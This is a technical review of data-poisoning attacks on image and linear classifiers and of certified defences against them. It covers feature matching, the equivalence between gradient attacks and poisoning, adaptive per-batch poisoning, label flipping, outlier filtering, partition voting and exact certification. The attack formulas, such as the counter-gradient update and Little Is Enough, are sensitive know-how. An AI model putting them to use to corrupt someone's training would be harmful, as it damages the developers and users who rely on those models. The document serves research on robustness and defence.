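An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. Such changes can move an image's features a long way, including in pretrained extractors. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) found that, in encoders trained without labels, the features of clean CIFAR-10 images formed separate clusters by class, while those of attacked images did not.

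Small pixel changes can move features far, yet Lu and colleagues failed to find images close to clean ones that produce the poisoned feature vectors. They call this surprising and leave it for future work. Both facts can be true because an extractor can be very sensitive to some changes and almost insensitive to others.

Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the extractor computes the features

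$$f(a,b)=(100a,\;0.1b)$$

The image (0.5, 0.5) has the features (50, 0.05). Raising *a* by 0.01 moves the features by 1 unit. To reach the features (50, 0.25), which are only 0.2 units away, the attacker has to set *b* to 2.5, which is not a valid pixel value.

An adversarial attack only needs to move an image's features across a decision boundary, so it can use whichever direction is most sensitive to the pixels. A poisoned feature vector specifies a value for every feature, including those that barely respond to the pixels. In the formula for feature matching with β = 0.25, the search can cover 99.8% of the distance to the desired features along a sensitive direction with *s* = 10, but less than 4% along an insensitive one with *s* = 0.1.

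The usual measure of sensitivity doesn't help the attacker either. An extractor's Lipschitz constant *K* is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of images. A large *K* allows features to change quickly somewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that the extractor can produce every feature vector near that of a clean image.

### Missing images or a failed search

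When the search for a matching image fails, there may be no admissible image with the desired features, or the optimiser may have missed one. The experiments do not establish which is the case.

Some feature vectors cannot come from any image. The final features of a standard ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs, so they can never be negative, but the objective for finding poisoned features does not prevent negative values.

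Vectors with unusually large values are also less likely to come from normal images, but Lu's two accounts of the same experiment disagree about how large the poisoned features were. The 2024 study reports that they were 4 × 10<sup>−2</sup> larger than normal features at 3% poison, which would make them almost normal in size. Lu's thesis reports that they were four times larger.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while the CIFAR-10 extractor computes only 512 features. The attacker therefore has more values to adjust than features to match, so these counts do not rule out an image that produces the harmful features. Limits on the pixels may still make many feature vectors impossible to produce.

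*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) provides indirect evidence that vectors without a matching image are common in some layers. The study computed features for 64 ImageNet photographs, added random noise to them, and searched for the image whose features best matched the result. For the lower layers of the VGG19 network, the search returned nearly the original photograph even when the correlation between the noisy and original features was only 0.3. This suggests that no image closely matched the noisy features.

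This would happen if most of the noisy vectors did not correspond to any image. But the effect was weaker in higher layers, and the attack on a linear head uses the extractor's last layer. The early layers of such networks often have more features than the image has pixel values, so some feature vectors there cannot match any image. Random noise also differs from features that GC has adjusted for a purpose.

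Restricted GC probably also missed images that would have done more harm. It searches directly for believable images that cancel the gradient, but for the CIFAR-10 extractor, feature matching found more damaging images within the normal pixel range. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods penalise distance from clean images differently.

The distance that remains after feature matching does not show whether an image with exactly the desired features exists, because the similarity penalty prevents the method from reaching an exact match even when there is one. Suppose an image *x* has exactly the desired features but differs from its starting image *x*<sub>0</sub>. The feature term is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, but the similarity term still has the gradient β(*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>). The next step therefore moves the image back towards *x*<sub>0</sub> and away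 from the match.

A more informative test would start from features that the attacker knows an image can produce. The attacker could compute the features of a held-out image, then search from a different starting point for an image with the same features, without using the original. If the search failed, the cause would be the optimiser, because a matching image is known to exist.

Lu's thesis includes an attack close to this test. The attacker searches for an image that looks different from a copyrighted picture but has nearly the same features in the frozen encoder of an image generator. Lu found such images, and a generator trained on them could reproduce the copyrighted content. However, this result may not carry over to a contrastive extractor, which, unlike that encoder, isn't part of a system designed to reconstruct images from their features.

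Many different sets of feature vectors may cancel the gradient equally well, so proving that no images match one chosen set would not prove the attack impossible. For the CIFAR-10 extractor, the head has 5,120 weights, ten for each feature, and cancelling their gradients gives one equation per weight. The 1,500 poisoned vectors contain 768,000 adjustable numbers, so there are probably very many solutions. GC finds one of them without checking whether real images could produce it.

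Running several rounds of the split objective would let the attacker search through this family for features that believable images can produce.

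## Can poisoned data imitate an attacker who controls gradients?

An attacker who can insert feature vectors doesn't have to find images that produce them, and in distributed training an attacker may not need data at all. A central server sends the current parameters to many computers, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own data and sends it back, and the server updates the parameters using the average of the gradients. In federated learning, the data stay on the workers, which may be users' phones. In a gradient attack, someone who controls a worker sends an arbitrary vector instead of a gradient computed from data.

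If the server takes a plain average, one malicious worker can control every step. Suppose there are *n* workers and the honest gradients add up to *G*. The attacker can make the average equal any vector *u* by sending *nu* − *G*. The attacker can then move the parameters from *w* to a target *q* in one step of size η by choosing *u* = (*w* − *q*)/η.

A direct parameter edit also reaches *q* at once, but it happens after training, so no further updates move the model away from *q*. A gradient attacker has to cancel the honest gradients at *q* in every round to keep the model there. An attacker who poisons data must cancel them too, but can use only gradients that some example produces. If this attacker also has to choose the examples before training, they cannot adjust them in response to what happens during training.

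### An equivalence for convex models

These restrictions don't always change where training can end, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for workers that may behave arbitrarily.) They study personalised federated learning, in which each user *n* has a local model *w*<sub>n</sub> and the server keeps a global model *w*. Training minimizes

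$$\sum_n\Big[L_n(w_n)+\mu\,\|w-w_n\|^2\Big]$$

Here *L*<sub>n</sub> is the total loss on user *n*'s data, and μ sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences between the local models and the global model. For given local models, the best global model is their unweighted average.

The theorem assumes that every local loss is convex and that the server's learning rate is constant. It also assumes that a user who supplies enough honestly labelled data gets a local model as close as desired to the parameters that generated the labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy this last assumption. Under these assumptions, a gradient attack that converges can bring the global model to *q* if and only if fixed datasets can bring it as close to *q* as the attacker likes.

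To turn a gradient into data, the proof goes through a local model. User *n* contributes 2μ(*w* − *w*<sub>n</sub>) to the gradient for the global model. If the attacker's gradient settles at *v* when the global model is at *q*, the local model

$$w_a=q-\frac{v}{2\mu}$$

makes the same contribution. The attacker labels many random inputs according to *w*<sub>a</sub>, and training on them produces a local model close to *w*<sub>a</sub>. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the attacker wants a global model of 1. The attacker's local model must then be 11, so that the eleven models average 1.

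The theorem sets no limit on how much data this takes, so it doesn't establish what an attacker can do with 3% poison. It also applies only to attacks that converge, and compares only their endpoints. It doesn't cover deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so labelled data cannot single out one parameter vector. The theorem does apply to a linear head on a frozen feature extractor.

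Farhadkhani and colleagues use the equivalence to apply known limits on gradient attacks to poisoning. If *F* of *N* users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the honest average stays below *F*/(*N* − *F*) times the largest disagreement between honest users. With one attacker among eleven users, that factor is 0.1.

### Estimating the honest gradients

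To cancel the honest gradients, the attacker has to know their sum, *G*. The counter-gradient attack of Farhadkhani and colleagues infers it from the last update. In their system the server adds the gradients instead of averaging them, so an attacker who sent *v*<sub>t−1</sub> in the previous round can compute

$$G_{t-1}=\frac{w_{t-1}-w_t}{\eta}-v_{t-1}$$

The attacker then sends the gradient that would move the model exactly to *q* if the honest gradients stayed the same:

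$$v_t=\frac{w_t-q}{\eta}-G_{t-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{t+1}-q=-\eta\,(G_t-G_{t-1})$$

The model differs from *q* only by the step size times the change in the honest gradients since the last round. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this error shrinks to zero for smooth convex losses and a small enough step size. The attacker must see the global model and know the learning rate, but does not need the other users' data.

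An experiment on MNIST tested the attack with ten honest users, each holding 6,000 images. The attacker's target was a model that labels each digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. The global model converged to this target. The attack failed when the penalty used the distance between the local and global models instead of the squared distance, because no user's gradient can then be longer than μ.

### From a local model to poisoned digits

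The remaining step was to replace the malicious gradients with a dataset. For linear regression, one example is again enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number. A simple outlier filter could catch such an example. The attacker could instead spread the effect over many examples of ordinary size, but the number of examples needed would also grow with the square of the number of users.

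For the linear classifier on MNIST, labelling random images would work in theory but might require too many images. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore moved random images close to the region where *w*<sub>a</sub> gives all ten digits the same probability. Labels there are more informative because they show where the boundaries between the digits lie. The global model adopted the shifted labels with 2,000 such images against 60,000 honest ones, a poisoning fraction of 3.3%.

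Several conditions made this easier than an ordinary poisoning attack:

- Many of the images had pixel values outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels needed about 100,000 images, and that test had only two honest users. If each of them also held 6,000 images, there were about eight poisoned images for every clean one.
- The labels were probabilities spread over the ten digits. An attacker who can submit only ordinary labels would have to submit each image many times.
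- Training started near the expected result, with some random noise added, because convergence was slow. In a strictly convex problem the starting point doesn't change the minimum, but the test doesn't show how long a developer starting elsewhere would take to reach it.

The 3.3% is also not comparable with the thresholds for pooled data, because the attacker's images train a separate local model that has the same weight in the global average as a model trained on 6,000 honest images.

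The CIFAR-10 experiment used VGG13-BN, a convolutional network already trained on that dataset. The attack changed only the last layer, and its poison consisted of labeled feature vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not quite correspond to data poisoning", since a real attacker would still have to find images with those features.

### An advantage that fixed data cannot match

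A gradient attacker can exploit what happens during training even when the losses are convex. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that average only the most mutually consistent gradients. It analyzes how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest example changes. If this sensitivity is low, the model must perform about as well on new data as on its training data.

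With *f* malicious workers among *n*, fixed poison adds an amount proportional to *f*/(*n* − *f*) to the sensitivity. Gradient attackers can add at least an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

As *f* approaches half the workers, the expression for fixed poison approaches 1, while the one for gradient attacks grows without limit. The lower bound for gradient attacks holds only when at least a third of the workers are malicious.

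In the proof, the attackers watch the honest gradients and send a completely different vector whenever one honest example changes. Poison chosen before training cannot react this way. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which holds the honest data fixed and covers only which parameters training can end at.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

An attacker who can submit new data at every training step regains much of this freedom. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) gave their attacker this power in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* to compare poisoning and gradient attacks on equal terms. The attacker knows the model's current parameters, the optimiser and the rule for combining gradients, but doesn't see the clean images in the current batch and has a separate set of images from the same source instead.

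At each training step, the attacker goes through four stages:

1. Compute the average gradient of some of these separate images at the current parameters.
2. Use it to choose a malicious gradient.
3. Adjust the pixels of a few poisoned images until their average gradient resembles the malicious one, clipping the pixels to the valid range.
4. Add these images to the developer's next batch.

The method comes from privacy research, where attackers reconstruct private training images from the gradients those images produced. Images that produce those gradients certainly exist, but a malicious gradient wasn't computed from an image, so there may be no image that produces it. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while the convolutional network in the experiments has 1.6 million parameters, so a few images can match only a small part of the possible gradients.

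Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the average gradient, so that each step raises the loss. The orthogonal attack makes the average gradient perpendicular to the clean one, which should stall training. The third, called Little Is Enough, shifts every entry of the average clean gradient *g* by a multiple *z* of its standard deviation σ across clean images:

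$$g_{\text{malicious}}=g-z\,\sigma$$

The attacker picks the *z* that changes the server's combined gradient most. If the server discards outliers, *z* has to be small enough for the malicious gradient to be kept. If the server uses plain averaging, a larger *z* always moves the average further, so the attacker searches for images that produce very large gradients.

### One per cent of every batch

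In the main experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues trained the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with four runs per setting. They set the learning rate to the value that worked best without poison. For comparison, they also trained on clean data, on random noise images, and with the malicious gradients sent directly.

When the attacker sent them directly, all three malicious gradients reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, even at only 1% of each batch. This happened with both stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the average gradient directly, and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update.

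Poisoned images were less reliable. With 1% poison, SGD and plain averaging, Little Is Enough made training diverge in three of the four runs, while the other two attacks slowed training slightly. The claim that 1% poison can reduce a network to random-level accuracy is therefore based on three runs with one malicious gradient and one optimiser.

With Adam, the same attack barely lowered the network's best accuracy. The table shows the highest validation accuracy in each run for Little Is Enough.

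| Poisoned share of each batch | Gradient sent directly | Poisoned images | Best epoch with poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's rescaling, which keeps a large gradient from causing an equally large step. The attack still wastes the developer's computation, since at 20% the network took more than five times as many epochs to reach its best accuracy.

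They also tested a defence called Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours. It was set to allow for up to 10% malicious gradients. At 5%, Little Is Enough got 91% of its poisoned images past this filter and drastically reduced accuracy. At 1%, a similar proportion got through, but this didn't guarantee a successful attack.

The poisoned images in these tests only had to have valid pixel values, so they could look like noise and carry any label. The attack did more damage without the pixel limit and less when the images had to stay very close to real ones. Stopping training early also limited the harm, which suggests that a developer who keeps earlier copies of the model could recover from a collapse.

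In the 2024 preprint of the same work, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier report results for a small vision transformer trained with Adam. Little Is Enough only slowed its training. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack could reduce its accuracy to chance level, but only with much more than 1% poison. The most effective malicious gradient therefore depends on the network and the optimiser.

### Counting poison that keeps changing

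The 1% is a share of each batch, and the attacker makes new images for every batch. Suppose a network trains on 40,000 clean images for 50 epochs. A fixed poison set with a 1% share would contain about 400 images, and the network would see each one 50 times. The adaptive attacker would make about 20,000 different images, half the number of clean images.

Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting a worst case and "an impractical threat model for now". Someone who plants pictures on a website cannot see the developer's parameters after every step or change the pictures in time for the next one. A participant in federated learning does see the model in each round, but can usually send a malicious gradient directly, which works better than poisoning images. Poisoned images would be useful to that participant if the server computed the gradients itself or required proof that the gradients came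 from data.

Bouaziz and colleagues write that Farhadkhani and colleagues also let the attacker inject malicious data at each iteration. This is true of Farhadkhani and colleagues' counter-gradient attack, which sends a new gradient in every round, but they chose their poisoned digits as a single dataset before training.

An attacker who recomputes the poison may not even need to change the images. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study an attacker who sees the parameters and the gradients and may change a limited number of labels in each round. For a linear classifier, changing an example's label from *y* to *c* changes its gradient only in the rows for those two classes. If *G*<sub>c</sub> is the row of the clean gradient for class *c*, the attacker ranks the possible changes by

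$$\langle G_c,x\rangle-\langle G_y,x\rangle$$

and makes those with the largest positive values. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice opposes the clean gradient as much as possible in that round, provided that the server averages the gradients. It need not be the best choice over the whole of training. In their experiments, changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable, whereas fixed label flipping at 3% had barely affected the MNIST convolutional network.

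### A diverted path has no fixed target

If the poison is fixed and its amount is below the threshold τ(*q*), training cannot settle at *q*. When the attacker changes the poison at every step, the training loss changes too, and training may never settle anywhere.

The model that estimates an average shows how much this can matter. Suppose the clean numbers average 0, poisoned numbers make up 1% of the data, and the developer accepts only values between −10 and 10. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the poisoned value at step *t*, the parameter changes according to

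$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,w_t+0.01\,\eta\,x_t$$

With a fixed value of 10, the parameter can settle only at 0.1, far short of a target of 1. But if the step size is 1.9, each step overshoots, and the attacker can amplify the swings by always choosing the extreme value with the opposite sign to *w*<sub>t</sub>. Starting near 0, the parameter exceeds 1 in magnitude within eight steps and eventually swings between about −1.9 and 1.9.

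With a step size of 1 or less, the attacker gains nothing by changing the poison, because a parameter that starts at 0 can never move more than 0.1 away. So adaptive poison is not always stronger than fixed poison, even when the attacker sees everything. In this example the attacker gains by exploiting an optimiser that overshoots, and the different results for SGD and Adam suggest that the optimiser matters for neural networks too.

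Below the threshold τ(*q*), even an adaptive attacker cannot hold the model still at *q*, because no choice of poison can cancel the full clean gradient there. But the model can pass close to *q*, swing around it or diverge, and the developer gets whatever parameters the model has when training stops.

The following results therefore describe different threats:

| Attack | Poison | When the attacker chooses it | Result |
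|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling | 3%, images with valid pixels | Once, before training | MNIST convolutional network loses 5.87 points |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | 3.3%, images with unrestricted pixels | Once, before training | Linear MNIST classifier adopts shifted labels |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 1% of each batch, images with valid pixels | At every step | CIFAR-10 network diverges in three of four runs with SGD |
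| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | 5% of labels | In every round | Accuracy falls or training becomes unstable |

The experiments differed in more than timing. Gradient Canceling kept the original labels, while Bouaziz and colleagues allowed any label. Their CIFAR-10 network reached only about 67% accuracy without poison, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18 in the Gradient Canceling experiments. On that ResNet-18, fixed poison at 3% with unrestricted pixels lowered accuracy by more than adaptive poison at 20% did with Adam.

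To test directly whether timing matters, researchers could save all the images that an adaptive attacker makes during one run, add them to the clean data as a fixed set, and train a new network. If accuracy no longer collapsed, the damage would have depended on when each image arrived. Bouaziz and colleagues leave attacks with fewer interventions to future work.

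## What damage can be ruled out whatever the attacker's target?

The threshold τ(*q*) can rule out only one set of parameters, and others may do as much harm. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore needs a certificate, which is a proven limit on the damage that any attack within some budget can do. The worst possible damage lies between that of the strongest known attack and the limit given by the best known certificate.

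### A ceiling for linear models

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate for developers who first discard outliers and then train a linear classifier with a convex loss. Let *S* be the set of examples that pass the outlier filter, let *w*<sub>∗</sub> be the parameters that training produces from the mixed data, and let *w* be any other parameters, chosen in advance. Then

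$$L(C,w_*)\;\le\;L(C,w_*)+\varepsilon_d\,L(P,w_*)\;\le\;L(C,w)+\varepsilon_d\,L(P,w)\;\le\;L(C,w)+\varepsilon_d\max_{z\in S}\ell(z;w)$$

The first step holds because the loss is never negative. The second holds because *w*<sub>∗</sub> minimizes the loss on the mixed data, so *w* cannot have a lower loss there. The third replaces every poisoned example with the worst one that the filter lets through. The final expression does not depend on which poisoned examples the attacker chooses, so it bounds the clean loss under every attack of that size.

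Any *w* gives a valid limit, and the lowest limit is the best certificate. To find the lowest limit, the algorithm repeatedly picks the admissible example with the highest loss under the current *w*, then adjusts *w* to lower the combined loss on that example and the clean data. The examples it picks also form an attack. For a convex loss, the total loss under this attack approaches the limit as the number of rounds grows.

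The guarantee is still approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter keeps the clean examples that matter.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested an SVM trained on data passed through a filter, which is given the true centre of each class and removes examples too far from it. An SVM's loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for distinguishing MNIST 1s from 7s and 10% for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, each represented by 2,048 features. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset.

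The same kind of filter did not protect a classifier of IMDB film reviews, where 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the classification. These features give an attacker a lot of room to place poisoned points that pass the filter, without moving the two classes further apart.

A certificate can be far above the real damage even when an attack reaches the limit on the total loss, because that total includes the loss on the poison itself. For example, suppose the model that estimates an average has clean numbers that average 0, a filter that accepts values from −10 to 10, and 3% poison. At *w* = 0, the certificate allows the loss to rise by 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. An attacker can reach this limit by placing half the poison at 10 and half at −10, but the estimate then stays at 0 and the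 clean loss does not change. The most harmful attack puts all the poison at 10, which moves the estimate to 0.29 and raises the clean loss by only 0.04. The loss on the poison mattered less in the image experiments, because the SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly except when there was very little of it.

### When the poison moves the filter

No real developer knows the true class centres. If the developer estimates them from the mixed data, the attacker can shift them. The filter in these tests also measured distance along the line between the two centres, so poison that moved one centre changed the direction of that line, and the filter let in examples it would otherwise have removed. With 30% poison, the test error rose to 40% on the 1s and 7s and to 22% on Dogfish.

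The guarantee survived small amounts of poison. With up to 5%, the certified loss for the 1s and 7s was at most 0.12. Computing this bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, not for protecting a deployed model. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their decoy parameters could lead to tighter certificates.

### Which data resist poisoning

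The contrast between digits and film reviews suggests that some datasets are harder to poison than others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined this in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They ran four attacks on linear SVMs with 3% poison and no defence, including the KKT attack and the earlier model-targeted attack that adds one example at a time. On any one dataset the four attacks usually did similar damage. Across datasets, the damage varied enormously:

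| Dataset | Increase in test error from the best attack |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | less than 4 points |
| MNIST, 6s and 9s | less than 4 points |
| Dogfish | about 9 points |
| Enron spam | more than 30 points |

A low error rate before the attack doesn't explain the pattern. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 percentage points.

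To find out whether the digits are safe or the attacks merely weak, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on an SVM for a simple case, two classes of numbers that each follow a bell curve. They then proved upper limits on the damage for general distributions. Three properties matter, all measured after projecting the data onto a line, as a linear classifier does:

- the distance between the two classes;
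- the spread within each class;
- the size of the admissible set, meaning how far apart two permitted examples can be.

A dataset is harder to poison when its classes are far apart and tightly clustered and the admissible set is small. Distance and spread determine how many clean examples change sides when the boundary moves, and the size of the admissible set determines how strongly each poisoned example can influence the boundary. Similarly, in the earlier bound for shrunken targets, a filter that halves the largest permitted margin doubles the minimum amount of poison.

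These properties largely explain the differences between the benchmark datasets. They also suggest that a developer can defend a model by choosing features that separate the classes better or a filter that shrinks the admissible set. But the exact result covers only the bell-curve case, and the best possible attack on a real dataset such as Enron is still unknown.

### Filtering by gradients

Filters based on distance from a class centre suit neural networks less well, because the distance between two images' pixel values means little. Sever, a defence by Diakonikolas and colleagues, filters outliers among the gradients instead. The developer trains on all the data, computes each example's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. The developer then removes the examples whose gradients extend furthest in that direction and trains again.

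Gradient Canceling (GC) should be vulnerable to this filtering when there is little poison, because the few poisoned gradients must be very large to cancel the clean gradient. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested Sever against GC on MNIST. The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points, before and after filtering.

| Model | Poison | Unrestricted pixels | After Sever | Clipped pixels | After Sever |
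|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| Fully connected network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Fully connected network | 10% | 9.77 | 7.66 | 5.10 | 4.46 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |

In every model, Sever removed over 40% of the damage from 3% poison with unrestricted pixels. It removed much less of the damage from clipped poison, which is harder to detect because its gradients are less extreme, and less still when there was more poison. Even after filtering, 3% clipped poison reduced logistic regression's accuracy by more than three times as much as the unfiltered TGDA attack did.

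Sever's mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the clean gradients are distributed. The figures in the table cover only one attack, and an attacker who knew about the filter could account for it when searching for poison.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a method by Levine and Feizi, gives a certificate for any kind of model, including deep networks. The developer splits the training data into *k* parts and trains a separate model on each. The rule that assigns an example to a part must use only the example itself, for instance by hashing its pixels, and each training run must be reproducible. The *k* models then vote on every test image.

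An added example lands in one part, so it can change only one model and therefore only one vote. Suppose 3,000 models vote on an image of a 7, and 1,700 choose "7", 900 choose "1" and 400 choose other digits. The worst a poisoned image can do is turn a vote for "7" into a vote for "1", which cuts the lead of 800 votes by two. After 399 poisoned images the count is at worst 1,301 to 1,299, and "7" still wins. The 400th could produce a tie. If ties go against the correct label, the number of added examples that a prediction survives is

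$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the winner's vote count and *n*<sub>2</sub> the runner-up's. With 1,500 votes against 1,000, the prediction survives only 249.

The proof holds whatever the poisoned images look like, whatever labels they have and however training responds to them, but it depends on how the attacker may change the training data. Altering an existing image can move it to a different part, which changes two models instead of one.

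Each test image has its own safe number. The certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that are safe at that budget and that the vote classifies correctly. Lu and colleagues attacked DPA with 336 poisoned images for 42,000 clean ones (0.8%). In the table, the accuracy under attack is the clean accuracy minus the drop.

| Model | Parts | Clean accuracy | Drop from GC | Accuracy under attack |
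|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 (no defence) | 92.35% | 8.25 | 84.10% |
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 91.33% | 4.68 | 86.65% |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 89.97% | 4.21 | 85.76% |
| Fully connected network | 1 (no defence) | 98.04% | 2.25 | 95.79% |
| Fully connected network | 1,200 | 94.65% | 1.29 | 93.36% |
| Fully connected network | 3,000 | 92.37% | 1.17 | 91.20% |
| Convolutional network | 1 (no defence) | 99.13% | 2.77 | 96.36% |
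| Convolutional network | 1,200 | 95.53% | 1.66 | 93.87% |
| Convolutional network | 3,000 | 93.15% | 1.52 | 91.63% |

DPA reduced the drop in accuracy in every case, by about half for logistic regression with 3,000 parts. But for the two neural networks, the defence itself lowered accuracy more than the attack did. The undefended convolutional network was more accurate with poisoned data than the partitioned one was with clean data. This is not surprising, since splitting 42,000 images among 3,000 models leaves each with about 14.

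The guarantee the developer gets in return is also modest. With 3,000 parts, logistic regression had a certified accuracy of 49.23%, while its accuracy under GC was 85.76%. GC poison is designed for one model trained on all the data, so an attack designed for the partitions might reduce accuracy further. The certified figure is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget against each test image separately, whereas a single poison set has to work against all of them.

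### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Partition voting works best when a model needs few examples to classify a test image correctly. If *n* clean examples are enough, a training set of *N* examples can be split to train about *N*/*n* models that get it right, and an attacker has to corrupt roughly half of them to change the result. In 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi conjectured that no defence can do much better. Under their Lethal Dose Conjecture, the amount of poison that a prediction can tolerate is roughly proportional to *N*/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the image correctly.

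Predictions that are easier to learn are harder to poison. With 42,000 training images, an image that takes 20 examples to learn could withstand roughly 2,000 poisoned ones, while an image that takes 2,000 examples could withstand only about 20. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images are harder to attack when networks classify them correctly from early in training.

The conjecture covers targeted attacks that add, delete or alter examples, on any dataset and against any learning algorithm. This generality limits its practical use. Suya and colleagues point out that *n* is usually unknown and hard to determine, and that the conjecture can be far too pessimistic for attackers who only add data to lower overall accuracy.

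*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the test example and its true label, then alters a share η of the training data. The error a learner can guarantee depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of points that the available models can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that if one of the models is always right on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order *d*η. The paper proves that if no model is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee above that of the best model is of order √(*d*η), apart from logarithmic factors.

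A learner can achieve the second rate only by making random choices. Suppose it predicts a fair coin toss from 10,000 earlier tosses by always picking the side that came up more often. The number of heads is typically within about 50 of 5,000, so an attacker can usually reverse the majority by altering less than 1% of the recorded tosses. An attacker who knows the next toss can do this whenever the majority would give the right answer, which makes the learner almost always wrong. A learner that picks heads with a probability that rises gradually with the number of heads doesn't have this weakness.

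These rates are for the worst-case distribution, so they can be far from what happens on a given dataset. A linear classifier of 784-pixel images has a VC dimension of 785, so, ignoring constants, *d*η reaches 1 when about 0.13% of the data is poisoned, and the guarantee no longer rules out any damage. But with 3% poison, each of the four attacks on SVMs added less than four points of error on the 1s and 7s.

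### Exact answers for very small models

A certificate with no slack would have to identify the worst attack itself. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does this for very small models by writing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker changes it. Other variables hold the parameters after every training step and the prediction on every test example. The solver tracks the damage from the most harmful attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack, and the answer is exact when the two are equal.

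The attacker may change a fixed number of examples, within set limits or by replacing them with arbitrary points from a bounded region. The guarantee holds for one random starting point and one order of the data. All the experiments used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. For a two-class problem with 100 examples and nine features, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. With six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid limit on the damage, but the best attack did not reach it.

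Exact solutions also show what optimal attacks look like. In a regression problem with 320 examples, the attacker could shift 50 of the target values and wanted to keep the training loss high throughout training. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

### Counting label flips

For larger datasets, researchers have to accept a gap. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only flip training labels and wants a two-class linear classifier to mislabel one test example. They look for the smallest number of flips that would let some linear classifier fit all the training labels after the flips and misclassify the target. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

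They therefore compute upper and lower limits on the minimum number of label flips. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target with the wrong label, train a classifier, and count how many original examples it gets wrong. Flipping those examples' labels is one solution, so the minimum cannot exceed that count. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part, and add up the results. A classifier that fits the whole dataset with *r* flips needs at least the minimum number in every part, so the sum cannot exceed *r*.

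The table gives averages over the test examples for three of their 15 datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Lower limit (flips) | Upper limit (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 and 0 | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Emo (text, BERT features) | 11,678 | 768 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 41 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |

For the digits, the lower limit rules out almost nothing. The upper limit doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the developer's training may produce a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had found and retrained, the new classifier mislabeled the target only 17% of the time for the digits and 33% for the census data.

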